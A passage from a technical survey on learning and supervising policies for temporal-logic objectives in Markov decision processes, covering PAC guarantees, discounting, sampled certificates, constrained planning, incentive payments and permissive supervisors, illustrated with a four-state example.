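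After enough tries, the learner can be confident that the trap has no exit and that an agent can move between start and yellow forever. It can then merge end components and compute lower and upper bounds, much as it would if the probabilities were known. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) do this by subtracting a margin of error from every observed frequency. The subtracted probability counts as failure in the lower bound and as success in the upper bound. If the shortcut leads to red in 9,000 of 10,000 tries, the margin at 99% confidence per transition is 0.016, and the value of the shortcut lies between 0.884 and 0.916.

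Their algorithm does not need to know $p_{\min}$. In stage $k$, it sets its guess for $p_{\min}$, as well as ε and δ, to $1/2^k$ and runs enough simulations for a PAC guarantee under that guess. Eventually the guess is no higher than the true $p_{\min}$, and ε is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. In the four-state example, both first happen in stage 4, where the guess and ε are 0.0625, because the smallest probability and the gap between going back and crossing are both 0.1. The failure probabilities from that stage on add up to at most 1/8. In general, with probability 1, only finitely many stages produce a policy that is not optimal.

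This is a stronger result than convergence of the satisfaction probabilities, but it is not a PAC guarantee, because the learner cannot detect when it has reached the decisive stage. In tests on nine standard benchmarks, with ten trials each, the learned policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On the one benchmark discussed in detail, the upper and lower bounds began to converge only around stage 16, so the agent may act well long before this can be proved. The implementation departs from the theoretical algorithm in several ways to keep the running time manageable.

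Akshay and colleagues show that a known $p_{\min}$ is enough for certificates, but the number of samples may be very large. Let $D$ be the greatest shortest-path distance from any state to the target. Their bound on the number of samples is polynomial in $D\,(2/p_{\min})^D$, which is already about $10^{14}$ for $D = 10$ and $p_{\min} = 0.1$. They leave open whether the exponential growth in $D$ is necessary. In their experiments, the condition that guarantees a valid certificate failed on three of seven models, yet the certificate was valid on all seven. However, they obtained each "true" model by slightly changing the model from which they had computed the certificate. The experiments therefore test how well a certificate tolerates errors in the model, not how many samples a learner needs.

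Other knowledge about the MDP can replace $p_{\min}$. Palasamudram and colleagues mention algorithms that assume a known mixing time, which is roughly how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour, or a known expected distance to the target. These quantities are usually as hard to obtain as the transition probabilities. Another option is to weaken the guarantee. Yang and colleagues describe a 2019 algorithm that runs for a given time and then returns a policy and the ε it has achieved, which may be 1.

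### What discounting changes

Many learning systems discount the reward for reaching acceptance by a factor γ per step, so a run that first accepts after $k$ transitions earns $\gamma^k$ instead of 1. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) explains why this makes the task learnable. It proves that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable, under a definition that no longer requires $N$ to be polynomial. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is an $H$ such that any two traces with the same first $H$ labels get scores within ε of each other.

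For the discounted reward, the scores of two such traces differ by at most $\gamma^H$, so $H = 459$ is enough when γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01. Without discounting, the only scores are 0 and 1. For ε < 1, scores within ε of each other are therefore equal, and the condition becomes the definition of a finitary formula. The theorem also covers reward machines, which are automata that give a reward on each transition, and geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator expires after a random number of steps.

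However, the learner now solves a different task. In the four-state example, an agent at yellow crosses instead of going back for the more reliable shortcut whenever γ is below 8/9. A larger γ avoids this here but may still be too small in another MDP. For example, γ would have to exceed 0.988 if the detour took ten extra transitions instead of one, or if the detour stayed short but the shortcut succeeded with probability 0.81 instead of 0.9.

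So no γ below 1 is safe for every MDP. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a more general result by Alur and colleagues that no translation of reachability tasks into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimality when $T$ is unknown. For some reward schemes, each MDP has a critical parameter value beyond which the learned policy is optimal for the original formula, but Yang and colleagues note that this value depends on the transition probabilities. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) analyses how to choose such parameters for a given MDP.

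The pair $M_1$ and $M_2$ shows that the discounted guarantee can be too weak for F h. With $p = 10^{-6}$ and γ = 0.99, the right action has a discounted value of only about 0.0001, so a learner with ε = 0.01 can pick either action and still meet the guarantee. However, the right action satisfies F h with probability 1 and the wrong one with probability 0.

### Guaranteed policies from sampled data

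DARSY, the tool by Badings and colleagues, guarantees a correct lower bound on the satisfaction probability of the policy it returns, but not that the policy is close to the best. It handles systems with continuous states, such as vehicles, and needs a simulator and a Lipschitz constant. This constant limits how much the distance between two nearby states can grow in one step under the same action and random disturbance.

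The tool DARSY divides part of the state space into cells and simulates each action many times from the centre of each cell. The Lipschitz constant bounds where the system could end up under the same disturbances if it started elsewhere in the cell. DARSY uses the simulations and these bounds to compute an interval for the probability of moving from one cell to another. It then forms the product of the resulting model with the DFA and runs value iteration from 0, always assuming the worst probabilities within the intervals. Leaving the region covered by cells counts as failure.

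This method does not need $p_{\min}$, because the intervals allow for failures that have not appeared in the samples. In $M_1$ or $M_2$, the same kind of calculation would return the correct but useless bound 0 until the samples included a transition to $h$.

Badings and colleagues tested 13 combinations of system and task, with 99.9% confidence for each bound. The table shows the guaranteed satisfaction probability for five of these combinations, by the number of samples per cell and action.

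| System and task | Model states | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Double integrator, goals in sequence | 2,809 | 0.794 | 0.978 | 0.997 |
| 2D vehicle, goal with a detour rule | 901 | 0.474 | 0.937 | 0.993 |
| 3D vehicle, goal with a detour rule | 127,501 | 0.330 | 0.915 | 0.991 |
| Mountain car, reach-avoid | 250,501 | 0.055 | 0.770 | 0.974 |
| 1D temperature control, reach-avoid | 1,002 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

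The detour rule is an example of a co-safe task with memory. The vehicle must reach a goal without entering unsafe regions, and if it gets wet on the way, it must visit a carpet before the goal. The vehicle starts in the wet region, so under the computed policy it drives to the carpet first.

The bounds can be far below the actual performance. With 1,000 samples, the policy for the 2D vehicle succeeded in all 1,000 test simulations, although its guaranteed probability of success was only 0.474. The bounds are weakest for long tasks, because the worst case can add a little probability of failure at every step. The mountain car needs many steps to climb the hill, so its bound is still only 0.770 with 10,000 samples.

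For the temperature task, the lower bound on the probability of success stayed at 0 even with 100,000 samples. A refined version of the method raised it to 0.738 by also limiting the probability of entering whole blocks of cells, which rules out some of the worst-case transition probabilities. With 1,000 samples, the refined version's bound was also 0, but its policy succeeded in 99.6% of the simulations.

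Even these small models require a lot of data. The 2D vehicle has 900 cells and 40 actions, so 1,000 samples for each pair make 36 million simulated transitions, and the most precise bound requires 3.6 billion. The tool generated and processed those 3.6 billion in 25 seconds on a laptop, but a physical robot could not collect nearly that many. In practice, the guarantee therefore applies to the simulator, and it carries over to the robot only to the extent that the simulator's dynamics and noise match the robot's.

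## A supervisor's formula and an agent's formula together

So far, one formula has described the whole task. In this section, the supervisor wants F(yellow ∧ F red), but the agent has only F red. The transition probabilities of the four-state example are known again. Three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Agent: F red | Supervisor: F(yellow ∧ F red) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| take the shortcut at once | 0.9 | 0 |
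| search until yellow, then cross | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| search until yellow, go back, take the shortcut | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first and last plans score equally on the agent's formula, so the choice between them depends on something else. The immediate shortcut takes one transition and the longer plan takes four on average, so an agent that discounts or prefers short runs will arrive without the parcel. If the supervisor records only arrivals at red, more data will not reveal the problem, because the agent arrives in 90% of runs under either plan.

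In this case, the supervisor can easily fix the problem by giving the agent the supervisor's formula, because every run that satisfies that formula also satisfies F red. The agent still reaches red with probability 0.9. In other cases, the two parties' aims may conflict, and then no single plan is best for both.

### Two thresholds at once

Xuan and Wang, in *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, give the example of surveillance drones that must return to base for inspection and charging. An operator may accept some risk of losing a drone if this makes the surveillance more effective. Each aim gets its own formula, and the operator has to decide how much to lower the probability of satisfying one to raise the probability of satisfying the other.

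In the four-state example, the supervisor's formula F(yellow ∧ F red) conflicts with the agent's formula if the agent is given ¬yellow U red, "reach red without visiting yellow first". The agent can't leave red, so the supervisor's formula requires visiting yellow before red, which the agent's formula forbids. No run therefore satisfies both. A run that satisfies either formula reaches red, which happens with probability at most 0.9, so the two satisfaction probabilities add up to at most 0.9.

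Suppose the supervisor requires its formula to be satisfied with probability at least 0.5, and the agent requires at least 0.3 for its own. A deterministic policy can't meet both thresholds, even with unlimited memory. Until the agent finds yellow, its only possible history is a series of failed searches, so a deterministic policy amounts to a fixed number $k$ of searches after which the agent takes the shortcut. If it finds yellow, it does best to go back and take the shortcut then.

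| Searches before giving up | F(yellow ∧ F red) | ¬yellow U red |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.225 |
| 3 | 0.7875 | 0.1125 |
| $k$ | $0.9\,(1 - 2^{-k})$ | $0.9 \times 2^{-k}$ |

The supervisor's threshold requires at least two searches and the agent's allows at most one.

The agent can meet both thresholds by choosing randomly between two plans. With probability 0.6, it follows the plan "search until yellow, go back, take the shortcut", and otherwise it takes the shortcut at once. The probabilities are then 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. No policy can meet thresholds of 0.5 and 0.5, since they add up to more than 0.9.

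### The linear program over expected visits

The general way to find such policies is to form the product of the MDP with both DFAs, so that each state records the agent's position and its progress on each formula. The DFA for ¬yellow U red has three states: undecided, satisfied and failed. The full product has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 states, but the agent can reach only seven. This is the same number as with one DFA, because in this example the agent's position and its progress on the first formula determine its progress on the second.

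The linear program for one formula had a variable for the value of each state. With two formulas, it is more convenient to use a variable for each state-action pair, equal to the expected number of times the agent takes that action in that state. Both satisfaction probabilities are linear in these expected counts, so a single linear program can handle both.

| State | Actions and their expected counts |
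| --- | --- |
| start, yellow not yet visited | search $x_1$, shortcut $x_2$ |
| yellow | cross $y_1$, back $y_2$ |
| start, yellow visited | search $z_1$, shortcut $z_2$ |

The agent leaves each of these states as often as it enters it. It begins once at start, and half of all searches fail, which gives the flow constraints

$$x_1 + x_2 = 1 + 0.5\,x_1,$$
$$y_1 + y_2 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,z_1,$$
$$z_1 + z_2 = y_2 + 0.5\,z_1.$$

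All six variables must be non-negative. The satisfaction probabilities are

$$\Pr(F(\text{yellow} \wedge F\,\text{red})) = 0.8\,y_1 + 0.9\,z_2, \qquad \Pr(\neg\text{yellow}\; U\; \text{red}) = 0.9\,x_2.$$

Adding the second and third constraints gives $y_1 + z_2 = 0.5\,x_1$, and the first gives $0.5\,x_1 = 1 - x_2$. So the supervisor's probability is at most $0.9\,(1 - x_2)$, which again shows that the two probabilities sum to at most 0.9.

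One can now maximise either probability while keeping the other at or above its threshold. If the agent's formula must hold with probability at least 0.3, then $x_2$ must be at least 1/3, and the maximum probability of the supervisor's formula is 0.6. The solution is $x_1 = 4/3$, $x_2 = 1/3$, $y_2 = z_2 = 2/3$ and $y_1 = z_1 = 0$.

To turn the counts into a policy, the agent picks each action with probability proportional to its count. At start, before it has found yellow, it searches with probability $x_1/(x_1 + x_2) = 0.8$ on every visit. The earlier policy, which makes one random choice at the beginning, gives the pair (0.54, 0.36) and has $x_1 = 1.2$ and $x_2 = 0.4$. Searching with probability 0.75 on every visit gives the same pair. The two policies behave differently from run to run, but they have the same visit counts, and the two probabilities depend only on those counts.

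The agent can also achieve (0.54, 0.36) without memory, by always going back from yellow and searching with probability 0.75 whenever it is at start, though this takes longer. This reverses the single-formula case, where the agent needed memory to attain the maximum and gained nothing by randomising.

### Switching after the first success

In Xuan and Wang's general version of the problem, one formula φ is the objective, and the probability of satisfying another formula ψ must reach a threshold. In their smallest example, the agent needs both memory and randomisation. It starts in one of two places with equal probability and must satisfy ψ with probability at least 0.9.

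- In the first place, it can go straight to a φ-state that it can never leave, or try for a ψ-state. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent returns to the first place whether or not it succeeds. It should keep trying until it has succeeded and then go to the φ-state.
- In the second place, it has to choose between a φ-state and a ψ-state, and it can leave neither.

The best policy satisfies both formulas from the first place. From the second, it chooses φ with probability 0.2 and ψ with probability 0.8, which gives overall probabilities of 0.6 for φ and 0.9 for ψ. A deterministic policy has to choose ψ in the second place to meet the threshold, so it achieves only 0.5 for φ. A policy that counts steps but doesn't remember whether it has reached the ψ-state can get arbitrarily close to 0.6 for φ by trying for long enough, but never reaches it.

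This problem always has an optimal policy with three modes. Until either formula is satisfied, the agent follows a policy that may randomise. If φ is satisfied first, the agent switches to a policy that maximises the probability of ψ, and if ψ is satisfied first, it switches to one that maximises the probability of φ. The agent can switch because a co-safe formula stays satisfied once it has been satisfied.

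The proof starts from an arbitrary policy and improves it in three steps:

1. Follow the policy until one formula comes true, then switch to the best policy for the other. This cannot lower either probability.
2. If the policy might wander forever without satisfying either formula, although success is still possible, redirect it towards success at that point. This cannot lower either probability either, and it makes all visit counts finite.
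3. In each product state where neither formula has come true, choose actions at random in the proportions in which the policy from step 2 takes them on average. For fixed proportions, the flow constraints have only one finite solution here, so the visit counts stay the same, and so do both probabilities.

The resulting policy depends only on the current product state. Standard theory on constrained MDPs has a similar result, but Xuan and Wang point out that it usually requires discounting or a single set of target states in which the process ends. Neither condition holds here, since the agent still has work to do after satisfying the first formula.

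The switch also makes the linear program smaller, because the program only needs variables for the states before the first success. When a run enters a state where ψ has just come true, the program uses the highest probability of satisfying φ from there, found by the ordinary calculation for one formula. If φ is F red and ψ is F yellow in the four-state example, reaching yellow satisfies ψ and leaves a probability of 0.9 of satisfying φ, so the only variables are the two counts at start.

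Xuan and Wang tested the method on a 4 × 5 grid. The objective was F(A ∧ F B), and the constraint set a minimum probability for F C. The cells B and C lie at the ends of two separate corridors with barriers on both sides. Each move inside a corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a barrier, from which the robot can't escape. The robot could meet thresholds for F C up to 0.64. Thresholds below about 0.21 made no difference, because the best policy for the objective already met them.

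Both figures agree with simple arithmetic. Going directly to C takes two risky moves, and $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Going to B first and then to C takes seven risky moves (two to B, three back and two to C), and $0.8^7 \approx 0.21$. Between these thresholds, the policy randomised only in the cell at A, where the robot decides which corridor to enter first. Solving the linear program took about 0.002 seconds per threshold.

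The experiment is small and mainly illustrates the theorem. The number of states grows with the product of the two DFA sizes. The method also assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities and controls the agent's policy, but a supervisor often has only indirect influence, for example through payments or restrictions.

### Paying the agent

In *Incentive Design for Temporal Logic Objectives*, the supervisor is a "principal" that pays the agent to take certain actions. Every $N$ steps, the agent makes a new plan that maximises its expected total reward, including payments, over the next $N$ steps. The principal announces its payments before each planning period and pays for an action only if the agent takes it.

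The smallest payment that makes the agent take an action is the amount it would lose by doing so, plus a little extra:

$$\text{payment} = V_n(s) - Q_n(s,a) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $V_n(s)$ is the most the agent can earn without payments if it starts from state $s$ at step $n$ and continues to the end of the period, and $Q_n(s,a)$ is the most it can earn if it takes action $a$ first. The ε must be positive because the agent might otherwise pick a different action that is equally good. There is therefore no cheapest payment scheme, but the principal can get as close to the lower limit on cost as it likes.

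Suppose the agent in the four-state example plans only one step ahead, and values the shortcut at 0.9, crossing at 0.8 and everything else at 0. Getting the agent to yellow takes two searches on average, and the supervisor has to pay 0.9 for each, for an expected 1.8. It then pays 0.8 for going back, after which the agent prefers the shortcut. The expected total is 2.6, plus an ε for each of four steps. This is almost three times the 0.9 that the shortcut is worth to the agent, because the supervisor has to compensate a short-sighted agent at every step. An agent that looked far ahead and didn't discount would value both plans equally, so small payments would be enough.

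If a probability of 0.8 were enough, the supervisor could let the agent cross from yellow and avoid the payment for going back, but this method always maximizes the probability.

To find the cheapest payments, the method adds the DFA state and the step within the planning period to the state, and then solves three linear programs:

1. The first finds the highest satisfaction probability.
2. The second minimises the expected payments among policies that attain this probability. Its variables are expected visit counts.
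3. The third minimises the total number of visits without raising the cost or lowering the probability.

The third program ensures that a deterministic policy works. Without it, the visit counts can include unnecessary loops. In the four-state example, ignoring payments, the counts $x_1 = 2$, $y_2 = 2$, $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$ satisfy all the flow constraints and give the supervisor 0.9. Under these counts, the agent sometimes searches again after visiting yellow. A deterministic policy could choose search every time in that state because its count is positive, and the agent would then never reach red. Minimising the number of visits sets $z_1$ to 0 and removes the loop.

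To do this, the supervisor must know the MDP, the agent's reward function and the agent's planning horizon. The agent then attains the maximum satisfaction probability at almost the lowest cost, and the computation takes time polynomial in the size of the product. The supervisor can stop paying as soon as the task is complete or has become impossible.

The supervisor may have to tell the agent what the task is, however. Payments announced in advance can depend on the state and the step, but they can't depend on the agent's progress unless the agent knows the DFA. After two transitions in the four-state example, the agent may be at start because both searches failed or because it found yellow and went back. The supervisor would like to pay for a search in the first case and for the shortcut in the second. More searching does no harm here, so the supervisor can still keep its formula secret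 by paying the agent to search and go back until the next planning period, then adapting the payments to what has happened.

In other MDPs, secrecy lowers the satisfaction probability. *Incentive Design* gives an example with the formula F(B ∧ F C) and an agent that plans three steps ahead. The highest possible satisfaction probability is 0.5. At the third step, the agent may be in its initial state, and the correct action there depends on whether it has already visited B. If the principal pays for the action that is correct when the agent has visited B, the satisfaction probability can't exceed 0.46. Paying for the other action also leaves it below 0.5.

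The principal can hide its objective at no extra cost if all transitions are deterministic or if the agent plans only one step ahead. In both cases, the principal always knows the agent's progress when it announces a payment. The researchers suggest that a hostile principal might hide its objective because the agent would otherwise refuse the payments. The theorem therefore also identifies situations in which such a principal could lead the agent towards a goal the agent doesn't know.

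The method was tested on two 5 × 5 grids with deterministic moves. In the first grid, the agent looked one step ahead, and its actions had random rewards from 0 to 9. Without payments, it moved back and forth between two cells forever. The cheapest payment scheme led it to the opposite corner in 10 steps for 9 units, whereas the shortest route would have taken 8 steps and cost 12 units.

In the second grid, the principal wanted the agent to visit A, B and C in that order, and the agent planned four steps ahead. Guiding the agent this way cost only 2 units plus 13ε. The solution included making the agent wait one step so that its next planning period began in a cell from which it couldn't earn any reward of its own within four steps. From then on, ε per step was enough to guide it.

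### Disabling actions

A supervisor that can switch off actions needs to know which actions are available and where they may lead, but not the agent's goal. It can then consider the worst policy that the remaining actions allow. For F(yellow ∧ F red), switching off more and more actions changes the range of satisfaction probabilities as follows.

| Disabled actions | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
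| none | 0 | 0.9 |
| shortcut before yellow | 0 | 0.9 |
| shortcut before yellow, search after yellow | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| shortcut before yellow, search after yellow, cross | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first restriction is enough to correct the agent that wants only F red, because it can no longer reach red without visiting yellow. Its best policy then also gives the supervisor a success probability of 0.9. An agent with unknown aims could still move between start and yellow forever. If the supervisor also switches off the search after yellow, every policy succeeds with probability at least 0.8. A supervisor with a threshold of 0.8 can stop there and let the agent choose between crossing and going back, but a threshold of 0.9 leaves the agent no choice.

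*Permissive Supervisor Synthesis for Markov Decision Processes through Learning* gives an algorithm that finds such restrictions automatically for its bound on the probability of a bad event. If no supervisor can satisfy the bound, the algorithm reports this at the beginning. Otherwise, it starts by allowing everything. A model checker looks for a policy that exceeds the bound, and the algorithm forbids a likely path that contributes to the violation. It then builds a new automaton from the answers and checks again. It also looks for paths it has forbidden unnecessarily. After finitely many rounds, it ends with a supervisor that satisfies the bound. There may be several agents, each with its own supervisor.

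The bound is an upper limit on the probability of a bad event, whereas the threshold for a co-safe task is a lower limit on the probability of a good one. Removing the dangerous actions is enough to meet the upper limit, but to meet the lower limit the supervisor must also prevent the agent from delaying the good event forever.

*Bounded Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning of Supervisors for Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* (Oura, Ushio and Sakakibara, 2021) covers systems in which some events are uncontrollable, meaning the supervisor can't disable them. At each state, the supervisor permits a set of events, and chance determines which of them occurs. In the four-state example, somebody pushing the robot into a corridor would be an uncontrollable event.

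The method accepts any LTL formula, but it first replaces the formula with a stricter safety condition. It uses an automaton that accepts a run only if the run visits certain marked states finitely often, and it treats a run as a failure if it makes more than $K$ such visits in total. Every run that stays within this limit satisfies the formula, but some satisfying runs exceed it. For F red, each step before red is reached would count towards the limit, so $K$ acts as a deadline. A larger $K$ makes the condition less strict and the automaton larger.

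The supervisor then works in two ways, depending on the current state of the product:

- If it can still guarantee the safety condition with probability 1, it permits every event that preserves this guarantee.
- Otherwise, it permits the uncontrollable events and at most one controllable event, chosen to maximise the probability of reaching a state where the guarantee holds.

Oura and colleagues prove that this supervisor achieves the highest probability among all supervisors that permit at most one controllable event at a time. Where the guarantee holds, no other supervisor that preserves it lets the system reach more states.

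Permitting several events is harmless for a safety condition, because if none of them can lead to a violation, it doesn't matter which occurs. The choice can matter when the agent has to complete a task. After a visit to yellow, for example, searching and the shortcut are tied at 0.9. If chance picks between them, the shortcut eventually occurs, but an agent that picks for itself can search forever. A guarantee for random events therefore carries over to an agent with its own aims only if the condition is a safety condition.

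The method can also learn the supervisor when the transition probabilities are unknown. Oura and colleagues tested this on two robots in a building with seven rooms. Each robot had to return repeatedly to its own charging room, and the two could never be in the same room. The formula for these requirements is not co-safe. In 100 repetitions with $K = 10$, the first stage of learning found the correct set of permitted events wherever the guarantee was possible. The second stage concerned the nine relevant states where it was not. After 200,000 training episodes per repetition, the learned supervisor matched an optimal one in all nine states in 52 repetitions, in eight states in 38 and in seven states in 10, although a theorem shows that learning eventually produces an optimal supervisor.

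### Formulas over features the agent does not see

A supervisor may also care about things that the agent can't perceive. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) studies this case for agents that learn from rewards. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It perceives its own position, the people and the objects, and it earns a reward for each delivery. The supervisor, called a restraining bolt, has separate information about the guests' ages and what each guest has already received. Its formula requires one drink and one snack for everybody and no alcohol for minors.

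The formulas are in LTLf or a more expressive related logic. The bolt runs the DFA for its formula and gives the agent the current DFA state, plus an additional reward when the DFA accepts. The agent can then learn with an ordinary algorithm, using its own features and the DFA state, without being told what the DFA state means.

In the four-state example, the robot might be unable to perceive whether it is carrying a parcel. A signal that changes when somebody loads the parcel in the yellow room would be enough, because the robot only has to distinguish whether it has visited yellow yet.

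This approach is less demanding than designing payments because the supervisor needs neither the transition probabilities nor access to the agent's own features, but its guarantee is weaker. De Giacomo and colleagues show that the agent can learn to conform to the formula as far as possible while pursuing its own rewards. This result does not give a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

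How closely the agent conforms depends on the size of the additional reward. Suppose the agent earns 1 for reaching red and a bonus $b$ if it has visited yellow first. Without discounting, any positive $b$ makes the longer plan better. With a discount factor of 0.95 per transition, the shortcut is worth 0.855 and the longer plan about 0.735 × (1 + $b$), so $b$ must be greater than about 0.16. A supervisor that doesn't know the agent's discount factor can't calculate this threshold, but it can choose a large bonus.

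When the two formulas conflict and each has a threshold, a bonus for satisfying the supervisor's formula can't ensure that both thresholds are met. Suppose the agent earns 1 for satisfying its own formula, ¬yellow U red, and $b$ for satisfying the supervisor's, F(yellow ∧ F red), without discounting. If $b$ is less than 1, the agent does best to take the shortcut at once, and the supervisor's formula has probability 0 of being satisfied. If $b$ is greater than 1, it does best to search until it finds yellow, and its own formula has probability 0. If $b$ is exactly 1, every way of dividing the total probability of 0.9 between the two formulas is equally good, so the reward doesn't determine which one the agent picks. No bonus therefore reliably produces a policy that meets the thresholds 0.5 and 0.3, although the linear program finds one immediately. The same problem affects any method that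 maximises a weighted sum of satisfaction probabilities, which Xuan and Wang mention among earlier approaches.
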